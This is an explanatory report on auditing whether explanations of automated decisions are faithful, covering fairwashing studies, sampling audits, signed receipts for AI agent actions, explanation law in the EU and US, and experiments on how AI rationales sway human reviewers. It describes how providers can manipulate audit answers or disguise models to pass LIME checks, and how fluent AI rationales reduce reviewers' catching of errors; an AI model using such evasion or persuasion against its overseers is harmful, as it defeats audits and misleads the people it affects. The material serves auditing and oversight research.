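In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They proved that an auditor who sees only one explanation can't expose the lie. Whatever the decision, half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden factor would have produced it, so the service can always explain one of those instead. A second customer can help, because if the bouncer lets in somebody with the same shoes, the shoes can't have been a sufficient reason to turn the first customer away.

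People could pool their explanations to look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many explanations this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should predict the decisions for similar people. To check a rule, an auditor needs decisions about several people it covers, so the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people each rule covers. Among 1,000 drivers' letters, about 20 will help to check a rule that covers 1 driver in 50, but probably none will help if the rule covers one in a million.

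The rules can easily be that narrow. In one mathematical example, a simple explanation either misdescribes at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are trustworthy. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, and broad rules based on a few signals can still be checked. A set of explanations that passes may still mislead in other ways.

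An auditor who can submit invented cases can look for two people who match on every attribute the decision is allowed to use but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan tried this on a credit model. Changing employment, age, foreign-worker status, sex and marital status together reversed 4.25 per cent of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27 per cent. They estimated that an auditor would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent sure of finding a reversal. The average reversal rates imply fewer pairs, about 106 and 1,700, but even these are a lot of queries for one refused applicant.

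Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination. *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but leaves the problem of incorrect explanations for future research. To find out whether a driver was told the truth, though, the auditor has to test the explanation itself.

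The answers to the queries may also be false. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 queries, divided equally between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. One defence is to include cases whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the auditor knows 20 of the 400 answers and the company changes two at random, the chance of catching it is only about 10 per cent. Hiding five points would require changing ten answers, which raises the chance to 40 per cent.

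Comparing the company's answers with a second source of data also helps auditors detect manipulation, even if that source contains errors. In one experiment in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), this comparison detected manipulation 80 per cent of the time when the company changed answers at random, and 57 per cent of the time when it shifted the model's scores. For a ride-hailing platform, the second source could be decisions that drivers have forwarded to their union.

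Decision records with replay are the lowest level at which an auditor can properly test the reason given for a particular past decision. The auditor still has to check the software version and whether the entries are true. Drivers' own records of decisions are also a useful comparison here.

An auditor with full access to the model, code and training data can read the code and find out whether it deliberately treats real and artificial inputs differently. But an organisation may have trained hundreds of similarly accurate models and kept the one whose explanations looked best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that retraining the chosen model from the same code and data would not reveal this, because nobody altered the model afterwards. The auditor would need a record of the models the organisation rejected. Bordt and colleagues add that using full access takes staff and money,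 and that it doesn't identify one correct post hoc explanation of a complex model.

### Auditing a sample of explanations

An auditor who finds one explanation letter faithful learns little about the other letters a platform sends. If a platform suspended 20,000 drivers last quarter and sent each of them a reason, for example, the auditor can test a random sample of those letters to estimate what share of the 20,000 are unfaithful.

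1. Obtain the complete list of suspensions, and have the platform deposit a hash of the records before it learns which cases the auditor will test.
2. Draw 100 cases at random.
3. Test every stated reason by replay, along with important factors that the letter left out.
4. Count each letter as faithful, unfaithful or untestable, by criteria written down beforehand.

The auditor, not the organisation, has to draw the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a dishonest company that supplies its own sample could keep drawing until it got one that looked fair and also passed statistical tests for tampering. The list of suspended drivers from which the sample is drawn also has to be complete, which the auditor can check by looking for suspended drivers known from other sources.

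Suppose 6 of the 100 explanations are unfaithful. The best estimate for the whole quarter is 6 per cent, but another sample might have contained 3 or 10. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample (0.06), n the sample size (100) and z is 1.96. This gives 2.8 to 12.5 per cent, or roughly 560 to 2,500 of the 20,000 drivers.

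The auditor can report that at least a few hundred drivers probably received an unfaithful reason. The result doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 5 per cent. It also doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive, or that next quarter's letters will be similar. With 24 failures in 400, the interval would narrow to between 4.1 and 8.8 per cent. Even with no failures in 100, the true rate could be about 3 per cent.

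Auditors need to take care with cases they can't test, because a platform could lose the records that would embarrass it. Suppose that, besides the 6 failures, the auditor can't replay another 10 cases. An auditor who dropped them would be assuming that they resemble the rest. A more cautious auditor would calculate one interval for the failure rate as if all 10 explanations were faithful and another as if none were, then report the full range, from 2.8 to 24.4 per cent.

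The average may also hide a category with a high rate of unfaithful explanations. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection system in which 23 per cent of all decisions lacked an adequate explanation, but the figure was 62 per cent for transactions above $10,000. This is one author's report of one case, and its adequacy score measures things like agreement between SHAP and LIME, not faithfulness. The problem still applies to any average. If all 6 unfaithful letters were among 20 suspensions for failed photo checks, the rate in that category would be 30 per cent, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. Because the auditor noticed this category only after seeing the results, the next step should be to draw a fresh sample of photo-check suspensions.

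### The European database of reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. Platforms also submit these statements to the public DSA Transparency Database, a large collection of explanations written by the organisations under scrutiny.

Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the EU's Digital Services Act database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before that role officially existed under the Act, apparently because it had its own programme with the same name. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier research that found platforms formally complying with the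 rules while leaving out many optional but informative details.

If two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they use different definitions. The contradiction doesn't show which, or whether anyone meant to mislead. The reporting form may be partly at fault. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' own terms and conditions and found a poor fit, partly because the catch-all category overlaps with more specific ones. A moderator may therefore choose a vague category when no other clearly fits. This evidence is tentative, since the language model's classifications of the terms agreed only modestly with those of the one human annotator.

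Consistent entries wouldn't be enough to show that the stated reasons were faithful. As Brandes notes, the database has to exclude personal data, so outsiders generally can't compare a statement with the evidence behind the decision. They can count categories and find contradictions, but they can't test whether a post would have stayed up without the stated violation.

A regulator with more access could draw a sample of statements from the database. The platform would have to produce the decision record for each one, and the regulator could then replay the decision. Because the platform has already published its reasons, it couldn't quietly improve them once it knew which cases the regulator had chosen.

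### Signed receipts and cryptographic proofs

Some of these checks could become routine if the software produced evidence that outsiders can verify. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every action an AI agent attempts. Three sets of rules apply to each action: the agent's permissions, the owner's instructions, and the conditions of the website or service the agent is using. The strictest result takes effect. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $500 but its owner wants a person to review anything over $300, a $400 refund goes to review.

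The receipt records the action, the exact version of each set of rules, the three results and the final verdict. Both the agent and the governance software sign it. An auditor with the same rules can then recompute the verdict without trusting the software that produced it. If the operator claimed that the refund went to review because of falling trust, the receipt would show that the $300 rule was enough to send it there.

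This guarantee depends on Kaul and colleagues' assumptions that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that the software checks every action before it happens, and that the receipts go into tamper-evident storage. A receipt also doesn't prove that its inputs are true. If the refund was for $4,000 but the software recorded $400, the replay would confirm the wrong verdict.

Receipts work for rules that an auditor is allowed to read. When the model is secret, *ExpProof* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of sealed copy that it can't change later. When it decides on an application, it sends the customer the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed both correctly from the committed model. The customer can check the proof without seeing the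 model's weights. The customer also supplies a random number, which should make it harder for the bank to rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result.

The proof rules out an invented explanation, but it doesn't show that LIME identified what drove the decision. It also doesn't cover the accuracy of the applicant's data or any letter that a language model later writes from the LIME scores. *ExpProof* assumes that the model's general design is public, so a crude switch between real and artificial inputs would be visible. But a neural network that had learned to behave like one of Slack and colleagues' disguised models might not look unusual, and the bank could prove, correctly, that LIME had found no sign that the model used race. An auditor would have to test the model on realistic applicants to discover the disguise. The commitment would help, because the bank couldn't substitute a fairer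 model before the audit.

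## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Giving a false reason for a decision is not always unlawful, even when an auditor can prove that the reason is false. Some rules require an organisation to give the reasons it actually acted on, others require only an explanation that people can understand, and the oldest are mainly about when the organisation gave its reasons.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

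In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission against a company's managers, who had bought shares while the company was reorganising. The Commission had based the order on court precedents about the duties of people in positions of trust. The precedents didn't support the order, so in court the Commission defended it by citing its own experience of reorganisations. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because courts judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order.

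The Commission then reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The doctrine therefore stops an agency from defending an old decision with new reasons, but it allows the agency to make the same decision again.

US courts rarely ask whether the recorded reasons were the officials' real ones. The Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after the government said it wanted a citizenship question in the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court looked at how officials had reached the decision, concluded that this reason seemed contrived, and sent the matter back.

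The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). The council had refused to house a man who had moved from Greece, and gave its reasons in a letter. When he challenged the refusal, a council officer told the court that the real reasons were different. The court refused to let the council rely on the new reasons and quashed the decision. Under *Ermakov*, a public body can use later evidence to clarify its stated reasons, but normally not to replace them.

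The officer's later account may well have been the faithful one. The court was protecting the man's ability to use the letter he received to decide whether he had grounds for a challenge.

Suppose a council's software refuses someone housing, and a language model writes the reasons only after the person complains. Under either doctrine, those reasons would probably carry little weight unless a record from the time of the decision supported them. But neither doctrine applies to an ordinary bank or ride-hailing platform.

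### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the European Union, companies' duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading case on those words, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. According to the judgment, the agency later sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". This account was easy to understand but could not explain the refusal.

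A court in Vienna asked whether CK had to receive enough information to check the explanation herself. Its expert thought she would need her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If the real assessment differed from the one sent to CK, the agency must also explain the difference.

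The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. A lender that sends a readable account of a calculation it didn't use would break the rule.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual can reveal reasons that a list omits. For example, a letter to the driver who also failed the photo check could list cancellations and omit the check, but a true counterfactual would have to include both, because the driver would have kept the account only by passing the check and cancelling less. However, a lender can still choose the most convenient of many true counterfactuals, and the Court gave no rule for choosing.

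A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. As a result, a judge may be able to test an explanation even when the person who received it can't.

### The SCHUFA rulings

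Credit bureaus usually produce a score and leave the decision to the lender. In a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this on 21 October 2026 in the cases of four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the factors. The Federal Court overturned those orders because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had harmed the claimants, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). The Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

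If SCHUFA sent a claimant's score to a bank and the bank refused the claimant soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). The claimant therefore doesn't need to prove how the bank reached its decision. Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, since the bank might have refused because of the applicant's income. The presumption still seems fair, because an applicant can't see the bank's records or rerun its decision.

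SCHUFA welcomed the outcome, but the written judgments are less favourable to it. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. SCHUFA cannot refuse with only a general claim of secrecy. The 2023 letters listed the stored data, the scores sent to customers and risk ratings for each type of data, but the Federal Court considered even this insufficient.

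The judges also doubted whether people are entitled to an explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. There is some sense in this, because banks receive different scores. A faithful account of the base score could still mislead a refused applicant about what the bank relied on.

Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb objected that people must now show serious harm before they can use their right to information, and that this gradually erodes the right, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Experte sagt, was die BGH-Entscheidung für Verbraucher bedeutet*. A new German law removes much of the problem for credit scores. From 20 November 2026, bureaus must disclose on request every score from the past twelve months, the data behind it and the criteria that influenced it most, according to inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*. This duty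 applies even if nobody has refused the person a contract.

### Uber's fine and the drivers' court cases

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 after finding that the company breached Article 22 by deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement. It also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two findings. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, according to CNIL.

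Neither finding is that Uber gave drivers false reasons. Even if Uber had sent every driver a faithful explanation, its decisions would still have lacked human involvement. Genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22, and therefore largely outside the special right to an explanation. This gives companies a reason to claim that somebody reviewed a decision, even if that person approved every decision without reading it.

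Uber considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says it ended automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Its appeal was under way in November, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

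In three judgments on 4 April 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal granted most requests by Uber and Ola drivers for information about how the companies' algorithms worked, according to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). The court found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic and that trade secrets didn't justify withholding information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

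In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to give its reasons to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*.

The fine punishes Uber for how it treated drivers in general, and no driver learns from it what triggered their own deactivation. To find out, a driver still has to request the information and, if Uber refuses, go to court.

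### The Dutch draft and opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch authority published draft guidance on what such a driver should receive. Organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation, usually before any decision. On request, they would also have to explain the specific decision. That explanation would cover the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

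The consultation closed on 26 May. The authority planned to publish final guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's conference notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

Under the draft, explanations should be both faithful and readable. In one of its bad examples, a loan applicant reads, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." In the better version, the applicant reads that the amount requested had the most effect on the refusal, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The draft also warns against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear. This advice suits a rule with a threshold, but an honest explanation of a decision made partly at random has to express some uncertainty.

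The authority divides models into those that are easy to understand, those that extra techniques such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can make transparent, and opaque ones. However, the draft cites a study that found no available technique complete enough for people to check the decision, so organisations may have to add other information. An incomplete explanation can still reveal a lot, as in the draft's example of a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue.

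The authority knows of no technique that explains an opaque model's decisions well enough. An organisation would have to work out whether it can meet its duty to explain before it starts using such a model. The reasons a language model gives when asked would not count as an explanation. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it.

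A self-explanation can omit factors that affected the decision, so the authority is right not to accept it as a description of the procedure "actually applied". But the draft may understate what tests from outside can show. A platform that replays a driver's file many times with fewer cancellations can truthfully report how the change affects the suspension rate. This comes close to the counterfactual explanation the Court of Justice suggested, though it wouldn't provide the weights and intermediate steps the draft also calls for.

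An article on Mondaq describes the Dutch position as one of the strictest so far and suggests that it may make lawful use of an opaque language model for such decisions practically impossible. The article advises companies to explain what they can, such as the data used, the policy, the model version and the options for human review. This information would help an auditor, but a suspended driver couldn't learn from it which part of their record led to the suspension.

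The law behind the draft may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land.

### Article 86 and newer European rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems for recruitment, decisions about workers and credit assessment, but not fraud detection in credit. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a person affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

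Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the software's output. But its wording doesn't clearly require an explanation to give the actual reasons for the decision. An answer such as "The system gave you a low score, and a manager confirmed the refusal" describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, without explaining why the score was low. If courts interpret "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case, that answer won't satisfy Article 86.

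It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's requirements for the listed high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a separate chapter with a general start date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, and a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply. December 2027 is therefore the safer date for anyone planning to rely on it.

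Two other EU laws may help people sooner. From 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive entitles people to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if software didn't make the whole decision. According to SmarterArticles, the explanation covers the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is more useful for drivers. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. As with *Ermakov*, this makes it harder for a platform to adapt its reasons to a later complaint, but reasons given on time could still be unfaithful.

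### The reasons US lenders must give

For decades, US law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, so "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and none of these requirements has an exception for complex models.

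In one respect this is the reverse of European law, because the lender must give its actual reason, but it doesn't have to mean much to the applicant. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. It must name a factor it used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary also doesn't prescribe a single baseline. It lets a lender with a scoring system compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants, and it doesn't exclude other methods.

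| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 42 | 22 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 58 | 28 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| **Total** | **60** | **102** | | **122** | |

Payment history is the main reason under one method, and income is the main reason under the other. A real scorecard has more factors than a letter can usefully list, so the choice of method can determine which reasons an applicant sees.

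Neither reason would pass the reset test on its own. The applicant would have 85 points with the average payment history of people who just passed, and 88 with the average income of all applicants. Both totals are too low to pass. Regulation B therefore requires the stated reasons to be factors that actually counted against the applicant, but it does not require them to be but-for causes.

### State laws from 2027

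California, Colorado and Connecticut have requirements for automated decisions that take effect in 2027. California's apply to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, employment and contract work. People can ask the business to explain the software's logic and how the business used the output. The explanation of the logic must let them understand how the software processed their data to produce its output about them. A general description of the software would not be enough, so this is close to the European standard.

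In California, review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to use the system's output, examines it and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws may still cover a system even when the human review is genuine, if the system's output materially influences the decision or is a substantial factor in it, according to Mondaq. Companies would therefore find it harder to avoid these laws by adding a reviewer than to avoid Article 22 that way.

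Colorado's law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, excludes content moderation and some fraud prevention. A driver suspended because software flagged possible fraud may therefore have no rights under it, although a driver suspended over low ratings might have some.

We do not yet know how strictly regulators will interpret these laws. A company may also need to find out what caused a decision before it can tell whether a law applies. For example, if a manager sees a risk score and then refuses an applicant, the company has to know whether the score influenced the manager.

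### When software refuses an AI agent

These rights belong to people, and in some cases companies, but never to AI agents. When governance software stops an agent from changing a customer record, the agent has no legal right to an explanation, and usually nobody else does either. The company that runs the agent may want one, but it has to get it through its contract with the software supplier or from its own logs. The GDPR doesn't help, because it protects only human beings.

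The law treats a refusal differently when it amounts to a decision about a person. If someone uses an agent to apply for a loan and the lender's software rejects the application, the person is the applicant, and the lender owes them the same explanation as if they had filled in the form themselves. In the United States, a company that applies for credit through an agent is also an applicant and can be entitled to reasons, although the procedure differs for larger businesses.

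The person affected may not be the agent's user. If software blocks an agent from paying a refund, the customer waiting for the money might have a claim to an explanation, but only if the decision used the customer's personal data and affected them seriously enough. A blocked payment that caused someone to lose their home would probably qualify, while a delayed €10 refund probably wouldn't.

The case is harder when a freelancer earns a living through a single agent, because the agent's trust score is then in effect a record of the freelancer's own work and may count as personal data. If a marketplace automatically suspends the agent because of that score, the freelancer loses income just as a suspended driver does, and could ask for an explanation under the GDPR. If another company calculated the score and the marketplace relied heavily on it, the freelancer could also argue, as in the SCHUFA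 cases, that this company owes the explanation.

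## Whether explanations help reviewers and the people affected

A suspended driver may want an explanation to understand what happened, find out whether the platform made a mistake, contest the suspension, or drive differently in future. An employee who reviews suspensions mainly wants to spot mistakes. Faithfulness matters more for some of these uses than for others.

People need a faithful explanation to understand a decision. A driver who believes a false reason for a suspension has misunderstood the decision, however clear the letter was. To avoid another suspension, the driver needs both a faithful explanation and advice that will still hold under whatever rule the platform uses next time.

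An unfaithful explanation can still help someone spot an error. Suppose a platform suspends a driver for a low rating but tells the driver in a letter that the reason was cancellations. A reviewer who checks the trip log because of the letter may notice that the platform counted riders' cancellations as the driver's. But the reviewer still doesn't know whether the suspension was a mistake, because they haven't checked the rating.

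A false reason usually harms a driver who contests the decision. If a platform blames cancellations for a suspension that was actually based on the driver's rating, the driver may gather evidence about cancellations, only for the platform to uphold the suspension because of the rating. A false reason can help the driver if the law holds the organisation to the reason it gave, as English courts normally do with public bodies.

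### Reviewers who read an AI system's reasons

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, let researchers experiment on its screening process. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates to screen 48 real entries to a health competition, with two and a half minutes per entry. GPT-4 had already recommended whether to pass or reject each entry. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale, and each person worked in two of these conditions.

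| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 would pass the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 would reject it | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Entries that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale added little overall. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds, such as its general quality. People working without AI passed 76 per cent of those entries. The recommendation alone lowered that figure by 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds, such as having no prototype, the rationale made no significant difference.

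Agreeing with the AI more often improves decisions only if the AI is right. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges and found that people who saw bare recommendations chose better entries than those who also saw rationales or those who worked alone. The team's later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that in a 2026 revision, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have kept.

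All three versions report that people followed recommendations more often when given rationales, but made no better choices than with bare recommendations. It is less certain whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI at all. The extra rejections would be a particular problem for a platform that suspends drivers, because its reviewers are there to catch wrongful suspensions.

Experts were about as susceptible as the other screeners. By contrast, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Expertise may protect people better when a question has a definite answer that they have learned to recognise.

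Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They recruited 320 people online to judge 20 cases each. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70 per cent of the time. Three quarters also saw explanations in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

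The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy didn't change significantly. People followed the AI's predictions more often when given a neutral explanation. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated language, slowed people down but had no clear effect on how often they followed the AI.

People can follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. An invented example with 100 AI predictions, 70 right and 30 wrong, shows how this can happen.

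| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that the reviewer follows | 60 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions that the reviewer follows | 18 | 21 |
| Predictions followed in total | 78 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 63 + 9 = 72 |

The reviewer makes 72 correct decisions either way, but catches only 9 of the AI's errors instead of 12. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis, where much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Their participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A reviewer who approves suspensions may never find out, so they have less chance to learn when to distrust the software.

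Experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues produced a more dramatic but uncertain result. People caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. However, the researchers' revised paper reports that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055), according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

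*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people review AI-made shift plans. The reviewers liked the explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted the plans. They looked more at the explanations and less at the plans, which suggests that they read the reasons instead of checking the schedule.

Reviewers may also avoid explanations that could cause them trouble. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers and judge real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI system rated one applicant as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed the influence of race or gender. They skipped the explanation more often when their bonuses depended on repayment, according to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente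 los consejos de la IA* (2026).

These habits can probably change. Stanford researchers found that people made fewer mistakes from relying too much on AI when the effort and benefits of engaging with its explanations changed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. A platform could, for example, reward reviewers for catching wrongful suspensions rather than for the number of cases they close. Several of the MIT Solve screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This takes longer, but it would give an auditor a record of what the reviewer thought before reading the software's reasons.

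### Consumers and litigants

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, ran a much larger test on the people who receive decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine making five invented credit applications. For each one, participants saw the applicant's details, the outcome and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision, and they earned money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was faulty.

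Each person received one of four types of explanation:

- all the data available to the algorithm
- only the factors that mattered to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the same combination, with the exact rule added.

On average, people judged best with the plain overview of the data. The overview helped them challenge faulty logic, such as leaving out a relevant fact about the applicant. But it made them worse at noticing incorrect data, perhaps because a wrong entry is harder to spot in a long list. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging its decisions, but their judgement was worse on average.

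Belton and colleagues suggest that details of a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it, but not whether the rule makes sense. A driver who receives the formula behind a suspension might confirm that 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 equals 0.75 without asking the better question of whether a phone's location should count at all. The experiment can't show whether any of these explanations was better than none, because every participant received one.

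An explanation can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it reached its recommendation, and the rest were given no explanation. The results below are on scales from 1 to 7 and come from a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

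| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised people's confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. But a fall in appeals is good only if the people who give up had weak cases, and nobody can say whether an imagined ruling was right. A general description of how the AI worked discouraged appeals almost as much as an account of how it reached its recommendation. This is worrying because a court could attach the same description to every ruling, including the wrong ones.

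Narratives seem most useful for helping people understand technical explanations. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, participants played a bank employee and answered questions about a credit model, such as which one-sentence summary best explained an applicant's poor rating. They gave significantly more correct answers when they had a narrative, called a SHAPstory, than when they had a chart of SHAP values. However, Marusich and colleagues report that the stories didn't affect how often people's own credit decisions matched the model's.

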